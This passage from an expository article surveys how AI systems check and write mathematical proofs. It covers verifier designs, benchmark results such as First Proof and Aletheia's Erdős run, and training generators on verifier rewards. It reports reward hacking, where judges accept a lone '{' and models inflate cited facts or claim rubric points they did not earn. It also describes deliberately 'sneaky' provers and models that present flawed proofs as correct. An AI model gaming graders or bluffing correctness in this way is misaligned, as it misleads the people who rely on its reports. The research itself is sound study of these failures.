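| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Separating the two jobs reduced the number of invalid solutions people would have to review by an average of 46% across the paper's experiments, and training the validator increased the reduction to 57%. However, the thresholds came from proofs whose correctness was already known. On a new kind of problem, a user would have to estimate the threshold from a small sample or borrow one from similar problems, and might lose more than 5% of the valid solutions.

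Validation might be easier because the proposer has to search the whole argument, while the validator is told where to look. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that a model often finds the real mistake in at least one of several judgments. A majority vote would throw away a correct objection that only one judgment contained. When they had gpt-oss-120B compare its own judgments and pick the best, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 46% to 54%, but the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 99% to 91%.

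*Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage*, a 2026 workshop paper, starts from the premise that accepting a proof requires confirming that every theorem's conditions hold, that the cases are complete, and that the argument reaches the stated conclusion. Its verifier, OC-PVerify, lists such obligations, concentrating on the riskiest, and checks them one by one. It also confirms that each objection concerns something actually in the proof, and can look for obligations missing from its list.

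This is a sensible response to missing cases, which a check of the written steps can overlook, but the results are mixed. On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the progressive method was still the strongest, with 90% accuracy. On the first 50, OC-PVerify raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of four proofs. In a separate test it reached 96% with no false acceptances, but it had a marking scheme, which an unsolved problem wouldn't have.

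### Writing out every step

Sun's verifier, which caught all ten invalid research proofs in the comparison described earlier, uses its computation to try to complete the proof. It marks every step "open" and tries to expand each one into a more detailed argument for the same conclusion. It must list any outside result it uses, with a proof or a precise source, and confirm that the result applies. If the expansion succeeds, the step becomes "verified". The verifier splits any step that is too large.

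The verifier marks a step as "flawed" only if it finds a specific false statement or invalid inference and, on reconsidering, confirms that the objection is real. Failing to expand the step is not enough. The verifier accepts the proof when every step is verified, and rejects it when it confirms a flaw or when five consecutive attempts make no progress. How long this takes therefore depends on how difficult the proof is.

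Requiring support for outside results helps catch plausible but false lemmas. One of the invalid proofs used a rule about coverings, in which one space wraps evenly around another several times. Under this rule, a quantity called the Euler characteristic is multiplied by the number of layers. The proof applied a version of this rule to infinite spaces, where it can fail. All three simpler procedures repeatedly accepted a flawed proof from the same AI system, while Sun's verifier rejected it.

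The three valid proofs that it rejected are also informative. One was the proof that took for granted that a group was linear. The other two solved a single problem in numerical linear algebra and took reciprocals of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. The problem said that the matrix was positive semidefinite, a condition that allows zeros on the diagonal, as in

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

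By the definition, the objection is right, because zero has no reciprocal. Specialists assume that matrices of the kind in the problem have strictly positive diagonals, but the proofs didn't state this assumption. *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, the workshop version of Sun's paper, calls such rejections "pedantic hyper-rigor".

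The phrase describes the verifier a little too favorably, since a referee who didn't know a field's conventions would be a poor reviewer of its papers. But the cause does seem to be missing knowledge rather than careless reasoning. The verifier reached the same verdicts in all three trials, so a vote among them would not have changed the result. When Sun gave it a reference solution and the background conditions for the problem about the group, it accepted the proof.

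### Choosing among many proofs

A system that generates many proofs of one statement has to rank them, and repeated judgments help more with ranking than with reaching a majority verdict. If three of 32 judgments of one proof are negative and all 32 judgments of another are positive, a majority vote accepts both, but the average score ranks the second higher. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging more judgments improved the choice of proof up to about 32 judgments per proof, but not beyond that.

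Judging every candidate proof 32 times takes a lot of computation. A knockout tournament, in which the model compares two proofs at a time and discards the worse, takes one comparison for each proof it eliminates. Mahdavi and colleagues combined the two methods. In one trial, they generated 256 proofs, reduced them to 16 by knockout, and judged each survivor 32 times. After the proofs are written, this takes about 750 model calls, compared with 8,192 for judging all 256 proofs 32 times each and 32,640 for comparing every pair.

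In a preliminary experiment on one problem, the second of the 2025 USAMO, this procedure selected a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did. The problem was at the limit of what gpt-oss-120B could solve. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems require only a final answer, the combined method got every answer right in all eight runs.

### Longer and harder proofs

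The gains from longer reasoning and more checks were measured mainly on contest proofs, which are short, and there is less evidence for long proofs. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if a proof consists of short blocks, each depending on only a few others, a verifier can check it in a number of calls proportional to its length, and the text each call must read does not grow with the proof. This matters because models tend to perform worse on longer inputs. On Hard2Verify, the blocks their system produced stayed about the same size in longer solutions.

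The theorem addresses the amount of text per call, but not the build-up of false alarms across calls. For example, progressive checking of a 600-line proof would take 127 checks to reach pieces of nine or ten lines. Even if each check independently had only a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm, the verifier would reject a sound proof of that length 47% of the time.

Extra computation has achieved least on difficult problems. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports results for GPT-5-mini when it is allowed to reject 5% of valid solutions. Voting caught 83% of invalid solutions on Hard2Verify but 43% on research-level proofs. Separating proposal from validation raised these figures to 86% and 60%, but the model still accepted 40% of the invalid research-level proofs.

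## Training a model to write proofs by rewarding a verifier's approval

In RLVR, a program rewards a model when its final answer matches the key. For proofs, researchers can use a verifier's score as the reward instead. The generator writes several proofs of the same statement, the verifier scores them, and training makes the generator more likely to write proofs like the high-scoring ones. This method needs no answer key, but the generator learns to write whatever the verifier scores highly, including faulty proofs.

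### Why a reward is a harder test than a grade

A benchmark tests a verifier on a fixed set of proofs. If a weakness makes the verifier wrongly accept one proof in a thousand, its accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points, and probably nobody notices. In a training run of 5.3 million attempts, the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, the same weakness would let through about 5,300 faulty proofs. The real number would be higher, because each reward for a faulty proof makes the generator more likely to repeat the fault. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward goes up but the quality it is supposed to measure does not, and it can happen without any intention to cheat.

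Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which weaknesses a model exploits first. Their judges compared final answers with a reference, a much simpler job than reading proofs, yet some of them accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. A trick like this can spread only if the generator tries it and the judge accepts it, so the researchers calculated each trick's *exposure*:

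$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in a training step, $p$ is the share of them that use the trick, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and works 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that appears in only 0.5% of responses but works 90% of the time is rewarded about once. The first trick should take over sooner, even though a test of the judge alone would rank the second as the worse flaw. In all 12 main runs where a trick took over, the trick with the highest exposure did so first, while the trick the judge accepted most often was first in only 6.

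A judge's accuracy poorly predicts how well it will resist exploitation when used as a reward. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

The exploitation happened only on hard problems. Under the formula used to train DeepSeek-R1, if a judge accepts only one of 16 attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.9. If it accepts 12, each gets only about +0.6. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only response the judge accepts, so training reinforces it strongly. This is a concern for difficult theorems, where sound proofs are rare. However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks by fine-tuning the model on examples, because only 19 of its 174,760 natural responses used them. Without planting, no trick took over within 300 steps.

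### Prover-verifier games

An earlier approach was to search for the verifier's weaknesses on purpose and train it on them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, paired a large "prover" with a verifier built with about a thousandth of the computation. Both were OpenAI models, and they worked on school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round had two phases:

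1. The verifier learned to score solutions with right answers above solutions with wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained against this verifier in two roles. As a "helpful" prover it had to write convincing solutions with right answers, and as a "sneaky" prover it had to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch, the prover's reward was

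$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

A wrong solution that fooled the verifier in one round became a training example in the next, so the same trick stopped working. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find a new trick.

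The main aim of OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) was *legibility*, meaning solutions that people can easily check. Training on right answers alone made the model's solutions hard to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging them as they did with less heavily trained solutions. But by the end of the prover-verifier game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could before training, and the prover had become more accurate.

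But it gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training on right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the original accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% without. They tried to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's job between a solver model, which learns only to get the right answer, and a translator model, which rewrites the solution for the verifier. In their experiments with smaller models, the solver scored 57.0%, the solver with a translator 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator was also required to keep only the solver's final answer, so it could have replaced the argument with a different one. This might be acceptable for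 a theorem, as long as someone checks the translation and not the original.

In this form, prover-verifier games can't train a model on open-ended proofs, because the games need known answers. They also count a solution as correct if its last line is right, so a verifier trained this way can learn to approve bad arguments for true conclusions.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check and write proofs

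Shao and colleagues started from human marks instead. For DeepSeekMath-V2, published in November 2025, they collected 17,503 proof problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. A language model wrote and revised the proofs, and mathematicians marked a random sample 0, 0.5 or 1 on the scale described earlier, where 0 means fatally flawed and 1 means rigorous.

The verifier learned to predict these marks. If the experts gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the verifier's reward was

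$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

so that a verifier that gave full marks to a proof worth 0.5 earned half the reward. A further factor, $R_{\text{format}}$, was 1 if the response had the required layout and 0 otherwise.

The verifier could exploit this reward. Given a flawed proof, it could earn full marks by scoring the proof 0 and inventing an error to justify the score. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which reads the verifier's report and judges whether the errors in it are real and whether they justify the score. It too learned from expert marks, this time marks for the verifier's reports. Its verdict became another factor in the verifier's reward:

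$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The average quality of the reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the increase may not be real.

*AdvancedMathBench* used a similar idea for the verifier described earlier. It based the reward on how well the verifier's explanation agreed with an expert's analysis of the same proof, which would have made invented errors easier to spot.

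Next came the generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the generator for assessing its work accurately as well as for the proof:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

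$R_Y$ and the $s$ in the second formula are both the verifier's score for the proof, and $s'$ is the generator's own score for it. If the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

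The generator earns a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof has failed and nothing for claiming that it is correct. But the reward encourages honesty only about errors that the verifier can find, because the generator's assessment counts as honest when it agrees with the verifier's. If the generator detects a fatal error that the verifier has missed, it earns at most 0.76 for scoring the proof 0 and up to 1 for calling it correct.

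As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new marked proofs to keep up. The researchers gradually replaced the human markers with repeated checks. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many independent reports. When a report claimed an error, the meta-verifier examined the claim several times, and the claim counted as confirmed if most of these examinations supported it. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were confirmed in this way, the proof got that score. If no report contained a confirmed error, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure did all the marking in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with those of experts, but they give no figure.

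The procedure can improve the verifier because many reports together catch errors that a single report would usually miss. The verifier can then train on those proofs with the correct marks and learn to catch such errors more often. But a proof with a kind of error that the verifier never catches gets a 1, and the verifier trains on it as an example of a sound proof.

The finished generator took on three contests, with experts marking its best proofs:

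- **2025 IMO:** it solved five of the six problems (83.3% of the points).
- **2024 China Mathematical Olympiad:** it solved four of six and got partial credit for another (73.8%).
- **2024 Putnam:** it solved 11 of 12, with minor errors in the last, for 118 points out of 120. The best human score was 90.

The first two results are of gold-medal standard. Both required a large search, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof, or 4,096 checks per problem before any revision. The 2024 contests had been public for about a year, so the model may have seen some of the problems. Experts also marked its proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model beat the gold-medal version of Gemini Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half. The paper also reports an advantage over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems,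 but DeepSeek's own verifier marked those proofs. The generator had been trained to get high scores from that verifier, so this result is much weaker evidence than the experts' marks.

### Making faulty proofs to learn from

A verifier also needs to train on a wide range of faulty proofs, or the generator may make errors the verifier has never seen. Textbooks and contest archives contain very few faulty proofs. In *ProofVerifier* (February 2026), Yang and colleagues made their own by varying the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the instructions it received. Some instructions asked for a new proof, and others asked the model to reword an official solution, which usually left it correct. The most useful way to produce subtle errors was probably to remove the key steps from an official solution and have a model fill them in. When DeepSeek-R1 did this with USAMO solutions,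 635 of the 715 proofs the researchers kept were faulty.

Three models labelled the proofs, giving five verdicts on each, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked small samples from each combination of source, model and instructions. If the models disagreed with people too often in a sample, the researchers threw out the whole combination. They rejected 12 of the 30 combinations audited, and in the other 18 the models agreed with people 94.3% of the time on average. The final set had 20,904 proofs. Labelling it took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for marking every proof by hand.

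Training on this set raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter verifier from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs that people had marked. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the increase was from 71.6% to 76.8%. Varied instructions seem to have mattered most. Without them, the smaller model reached only 69.9%, which is below where it started. (That test also removed two thirds of the data, so variety may not be the whole explanation.)

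The smaller verifier is still far from reliable enough to serve safely as a reward. Its results for different kinds of error imply that it rejected about 57% of faulty proofs, up from 44%. On proofs written in the style of a mathematics forum, it improved by only 1.5 points. Requiring all five verdicts to agree also removes the proofs that models find hard to judge, and keeps any on which they all make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues used their verifiers to choose among finished proofs, but have not yet trained a generator with them.

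They also found that a verifier can exploit its own reward. Early in training, their models were lenient, and accepting a proof took far fewer words than rejecting it, which required explaining an error. The usual training formula gives every response the same total weight, so each word of a short response counts for more. This reinforced quick approvals, and the verifiers drifted towards almost empty reasoning. Giving every word the same weight instead led to long, repetitive reports. A mixture of 60% of the first rule and 40% of the second kept training stable.

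### Small proof writers with models as graders

The most informative open experiment on training a generator is by Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), who trained QED-Nano, a proof-writing model with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including faulty ones, and then used reinforcement learning on olympiad problems. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme, and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, used it to mark the proofs from 0 to 7.

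| Stage of training | ProofBench | IMO-ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| After imitation | 33.3% | 39.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 44.9% | 40.0% |

Rewarding the grader's approval added nearly 12 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where practically all of the gain came from imitation. Gemini 3 Pro marked both tests, so the improvement isn't just from learning to meet the training grader's criteria, although Gemini had also written the marking schemes for training.

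An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the grader. Gemini's marks were sometimes slightly generous, and one was much too high. It was given to a solution to problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, produced with extra computation, that contained an algebraic error and too many gaps. The researchers don't regard this solution as exploitation because other models often attempted the problem in a similar way. The finding is encouraging, but one person read a limited number of proofs and compared them with Gemini's marks rather than those of gpt-oss-20B, the grader used in training.

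The choice of problems may have helped too. Qu and colleagues left out problems that the original model never solved, to save computation. If the findings of Lyu and colleagues carry over to proofs, these are the problems where a faulty proof would have been most likely to be the only one rewarded.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) took a different approach to hard problems. It used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader, turned failed proofs into repair exercises, and had the model keep practising on rare proofs that had passed. The paper says this kind of reward is closer to the real goal but "more vulnerable to judge artifacts", and it includes a safeguard against proofs that win approval through their formatting. Repeated practice adds another risk, because the model would keep practising on a faulty proof if the grader had wrongly passed it.

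### Rising rewards without better work

The clear measurements of rewards rising without any matching improvement in quality come from tasks other than writing proofs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge decided which checklist items each answer satisfied, and three stronger models that took no part in the training judged the same answers.

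Before training, the weaker of two judges, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of the medical items. During training, the researchers looked only at the items that the model had just started to get credit for. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The reward rose throughout. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

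The gap is clearest when true quality can be calculated exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used programs that allow or block an action according to ten facts about it. The model had to say which facts had decided the outcome, which a computer could also work out exactly. One reward checked only whether the facts it cited were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite too many, such as eight when only three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871 on average.

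A proof grader could have the same weakness if it gave points for each expected step but deducted none for false statements elsewhere. However, Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a language model as the judge, and it did no harm in their setting, so an imperfect model judge isn't necessarily easy to exploit.

Researchers have tested several remedies:

- **A better judge.** With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 15% to 28% of the newly credited items were wrong, depending on the subject and stage of training, with no upward trend. The model also kept improving on the medical benchmark.
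- **Limits on how training changes the model.** In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics learned to fool a small judge with extra brackets and web-page tags. A penalty for moving too far from the original model greatly reduced this. A penalty on steep changes in the training objective did too, and left the model more accurate.
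- **Quoted evidence.** The model in *OPD Before RL* (2026) increasingly claimed to have met the marking criteria when the required derivation was missing. The researchers had another judge regrade such responses and quote the text that earned each point.
- **Stopping early.** Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gives to good answers when it can and can't see the checklist. The difference stopped shrinking at about the time that real improvement stopped, whereas the reward gave no warning.
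- **Blocking known tricks.** Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick by rule in each of four runs. In all four, the model exploited a different one.

A better judge doesn't help if the checklist is incomplete. Even with gpt-oss-120B as the judge, strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the checklist but the original model's answers when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but contained more factual errors.

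None of these experiments used written proofs, and most relied on other models, not human experts, to judge the real quality. No one has yet measured well how far a generator's reward for proofs can rise above what mathematicians would give it. QED-Nano's small human check suggests that the gap isn't always large. However, Mahdavi and colleagues trained a verifier that seemed to learn more about the style of proofs than about their mathematics. A generator could get high rewards from such a verifier by writing in the right style, which is one way the gap could grow.

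### Improving together or going wrong together

Shao and colleagues describe the verifier and generator as improving each other. A better verifier trains a better generator, which then writes proofs that are harder to check, and these are used to train the verifier further. But the two models may also come to miss the same kinds of errors. The generator would then learn to write proofs containing those errors, and both models would appear to be improving.

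The contest results are the best evidence for the optimistic view. On the 20 problems that DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved, its proofs had passed all 64 of its own checks, and human experts agreed they were correct. On the other problems, it could usually identify the real faults in its proofs. If training had created serious blind spots for olympiad mathematics, the experts should have rejected more of the proofs the model was sure of. Kirchner and colleagues' experiments also support this view, because their verifier became harder to fool with each round.

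But the verifier did not become more robust when it was as large as the prover. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. DeepSeekMath-V2 has this similarity, since its generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier. The comparison is loose, because nobody trained DeepSeek's generator to deceive and DeepSeek's verifier writes out its reasoning.

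Using an unrelated model as the verifier might not be enough either. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge made about seven times as many exploitable mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges, for instance, gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement or counted claims that were not in the answer. Proof verifiers make much the same mistake when they fill in a missing argument.

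All the systems that improved also had some outside source of truth. Kirchner and colleagues used known answers, and Shao and colleagues began with expert marks. It is less clear what happens when training continues for long on the models' own labels, since DeepSeek did this for only two rounds. A direct test would be to collect the proofs that pass every check at each stage of training and have mathematicians mark them without seeing the scores. If the share of sound proofs fell as training went on, the generator would be learning to write flawed proofs that the verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues published expert marks only for the final model's proofs, all on contest-style problems, where experts can recognize a correct proof fairly quickly.

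## Checking AI proofs of open research problems in ordinary language

A verifier that works well on contest proofs can be nearly useless on open problems, even with the same error rates, because sound proofs are so rare there that most of the proofs it accepts are faulty.

### When nearly every attempt fails

The search system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* officially took part in the 2026 IMO, so its two verifiers can be compared with the contest's graders. Both verifiers gave its proofs roughly 32 points out of 42. The official graders gave them 30, just above the gold medal cutoff. The whole difference came from the two problems the system failed to solve, for which the graders gave one point each. The proofs for the other four problems were sound, so a lenient verifier could not overrate them.

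Now suppose that only one attempt in 1,000 is sound, and that a verifier accepts 90% of sound proofs and 5% of unsound ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 90 of the 100 sound proofs and 4,995 of the 99,900 unsound ones. The share of accepted proofs that are sound is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 4995} \approx 1.8\%$$

An expert going through the accepted pile would read about 55 faulty proofs for every sound one. The result depends heavily on how many attempts were sound to begin with:

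| Share of attempts that are sound | Share of accepted proofs that are sound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 3% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

The middle row uses a measured rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Only the newest model solved any, succeeding in about 3% of attempts, and 63 remain open. Every solution had a formal proof, so the 3% doesn't depend on a reader judging the proofs correctly.

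Checking a proof again helps if the verifier's errors are independent. When one proof in 1,000 is sound, requiring a second approval raises the share of approved proofs that are sound from 1.8% to about 24%, and requiring a third raises it to about 85%. But if one unsound proof in 100 passes every check, that share can't rise above about 9%, however many checks the verifier runs.

If a system can't solve a problem but keeps writing drafts until its verifier approves one, it will eventually get a false approval. With the same 5% rate and independent errors, the chance that the verifier approves at least one of 20 drafts is 64%.

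### First Proof

Open problems are hard to use for testing AI systems because nobody knows the answers. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, instead uses questions that people have answered in their own research but not yet published.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first ten questions in February. Its eleven organizers contributed at most one each, and most of the questions were lemmas from larger works, with proofs of about five pages or less. The organizers had tried about 20 questions on public models and kept only those for which the models found no earlier answer. They posted their own answers encrypted and revealed them about a week later. They set no formal grading scheme, but noted that a human expert has to judge the answers because a question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples.

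According to the technology news site The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up under expert review. Other groups then submitted their own attempts, which mathematicians discussed on a message board. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organizers found some of these attempts nearly impossible to vet.

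OpenAI tried a stronger internal model on all ten problems and, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), gave at least five of the proofs a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. The faulty proof came out of a process in which staff passed proofs back and forth between the internal model and ChatGPT for verification and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts.

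The second batch, in June 2026, was the first with formal grades. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were academic "harnesses", programs that call public models repeatedly and have them check each other's work. Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages that an expert had refereed.

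The systems produced 39 solutions. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade the solutions, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without further review.

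Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system. One system impressed the referees with a correct proof for a problem about random partial differential equations, using a different route from the human proof. But many finished proofs failed. The best system was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) credits it with six problems, while *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) credits it with six or seven, because some answers fell on the edge of the pass mark. A council of models from three companies had vetted or improved all nine solutions that ProofCouncil submitted, yet two or three failed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted ten solutions and got four or five right.

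These scores and the published ranking imply that at least 15 of the 39 solutions failed. Barkallah and colleagues discarded every solution from one of the four systems because each contained many errors, so probably more than half failed.

The referees often found that a solution covered the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but the hardest steps only briefly. The only support for a key claim might be a reference to "standard arguments" or a citation of a paper that didn't contain the result. This is a problem for step-by-step checking, because if the difficulty of a 50-step proof lies in two steps, a verifier can judge the other 48 correctly, 96% of the total, and still be wrong about the proof.

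Expert grading was also laborious. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Howlett that it is "kind of a painful, thankless task". For some systems, a single wrong answer cost almost $1,000. The two-day meeting replaced a review that usually takes half a year or more, so the referees may have missed some errors too, although each solution had at least two readers.

A third batch followed in October, with human proofs of up to twelve pages. This time referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could score worse than no proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It therefore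 passed three of the five it answered.

The very good score of nine passes out of ten was for questions that people had already answered in twelve pages or fewer. Nobody knows whether an open problem has a short proof, so the 3% success rate on *FrontierMath Erdős* is probably a better guide to what a checker will face.

### Aletheia's answers

Google DeepMind built Aletheia, a research agent, partly to reduce the number of bad proofs that mathematicians have to read. Its generator, verifier and reviser are all based on the Gemini model and work in ordinary language. They take turns until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

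The verifier is separate because a model often overlooks flaws in a proof while writing it, as DeepSeek had also found. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, suggest that training may encourage the model to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that it returned answers to 212 of them. Mathematicians marked 200 of these definitely right or wrong, and found the other 12 ambiguous. Of the 200:

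- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 (25%) were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one.
- 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the intended question.

Someone had already published solutions to nine of the 13. The other four results were new, but two of them solved only part of a problem.

The team couldn't have read answers to all 700 problems, so the verifier still made the project feasible by cutting the list to 212. But on about 22% of the problems that Aletheia failed to solve (137 of 625, excluding the ambiguous ones), it returned a wrong proof that its verifier had approved. Nobody read the answers the verifier held back, so the number of sound proofs it rejected is unknown.

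Checking steps can't catch the kind of error in the 50 misdirected answers, because every step may be valid for the wrong question. Barkallah and colleagues guard against this by separately asking a model whether the statement in the proof matches the original problem. Sometimes the original problem is itself misstated. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as the database gave it. The database had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated it there.

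Searching the literature took longer than checking the mathematics. At one point the team believed it had nine new autonomous solutions. The number fell to four as people found earlier solutions, and none of the drop came from mathematical errors.

Even the experts didn't always agree on whether a proof was correct. Five mathematicians read the first solution to problem 1051, which justified one important deduction by citing "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four thought this was acceptable, but the fifth thought it was too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team used a different solution from a later run.

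*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how two newer versions of Aletheia tried the first batch of First Proof problems. Both versions returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. The team drew on its own expertise to choose the better solution to each problem, and a majority of the experts consulted accepted all six of those chosen. Nine of all twelve solutions passed. The second figure is a fairer measure of the verifier because it does not depend on the team's choices. Google recruited the experts, and some of them had ties to the company.

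One of the three failures was the proof with the false rule about Euler characteristics, described earlier. In a final review, a model had rated this proof "fixable", revised it and passed it without removing the fatal error. Sun later tested a step-level verifier on the same proof, after removing a second argument that depended on the faulty one and adding an assumption that specialists take for granted. Without these changes, the verifier might have rejected the proof for a lesser reason, so its success on this proof is slightly less impressive than it looks.

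The experts disagreed only on problem 8, where five of seven accepted the solution. They broadly agreed about the mathematics, and none reported an actual error. They disagreed about whether the vague passages needed minor revisions or made the proof incomplete.

Across four sets of problems, the share of Aletheia's answers that people accepted varied greatly:

| Problems | Answers returned | Accepted, of those returned |
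|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style problems | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| Doctoral-level exercises | under 60% | over 82% |
| First Proof, both versions | 12 of 20 | 75% |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 31.5% (6.5% for the intended question) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Graders could give partial marks on the olympiad problems, the First Proof figure is based on twelve answers, and the Erdős run used an older and considerably weaker base model. But the share falls as the problems get harder, which is what the base-rate calculation predicts.

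### Nine readers for one disproof

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$, and in particular more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for every fixed $\delta$ above 0. The model constructed an infinite family of arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for one fixed $\delta$ above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

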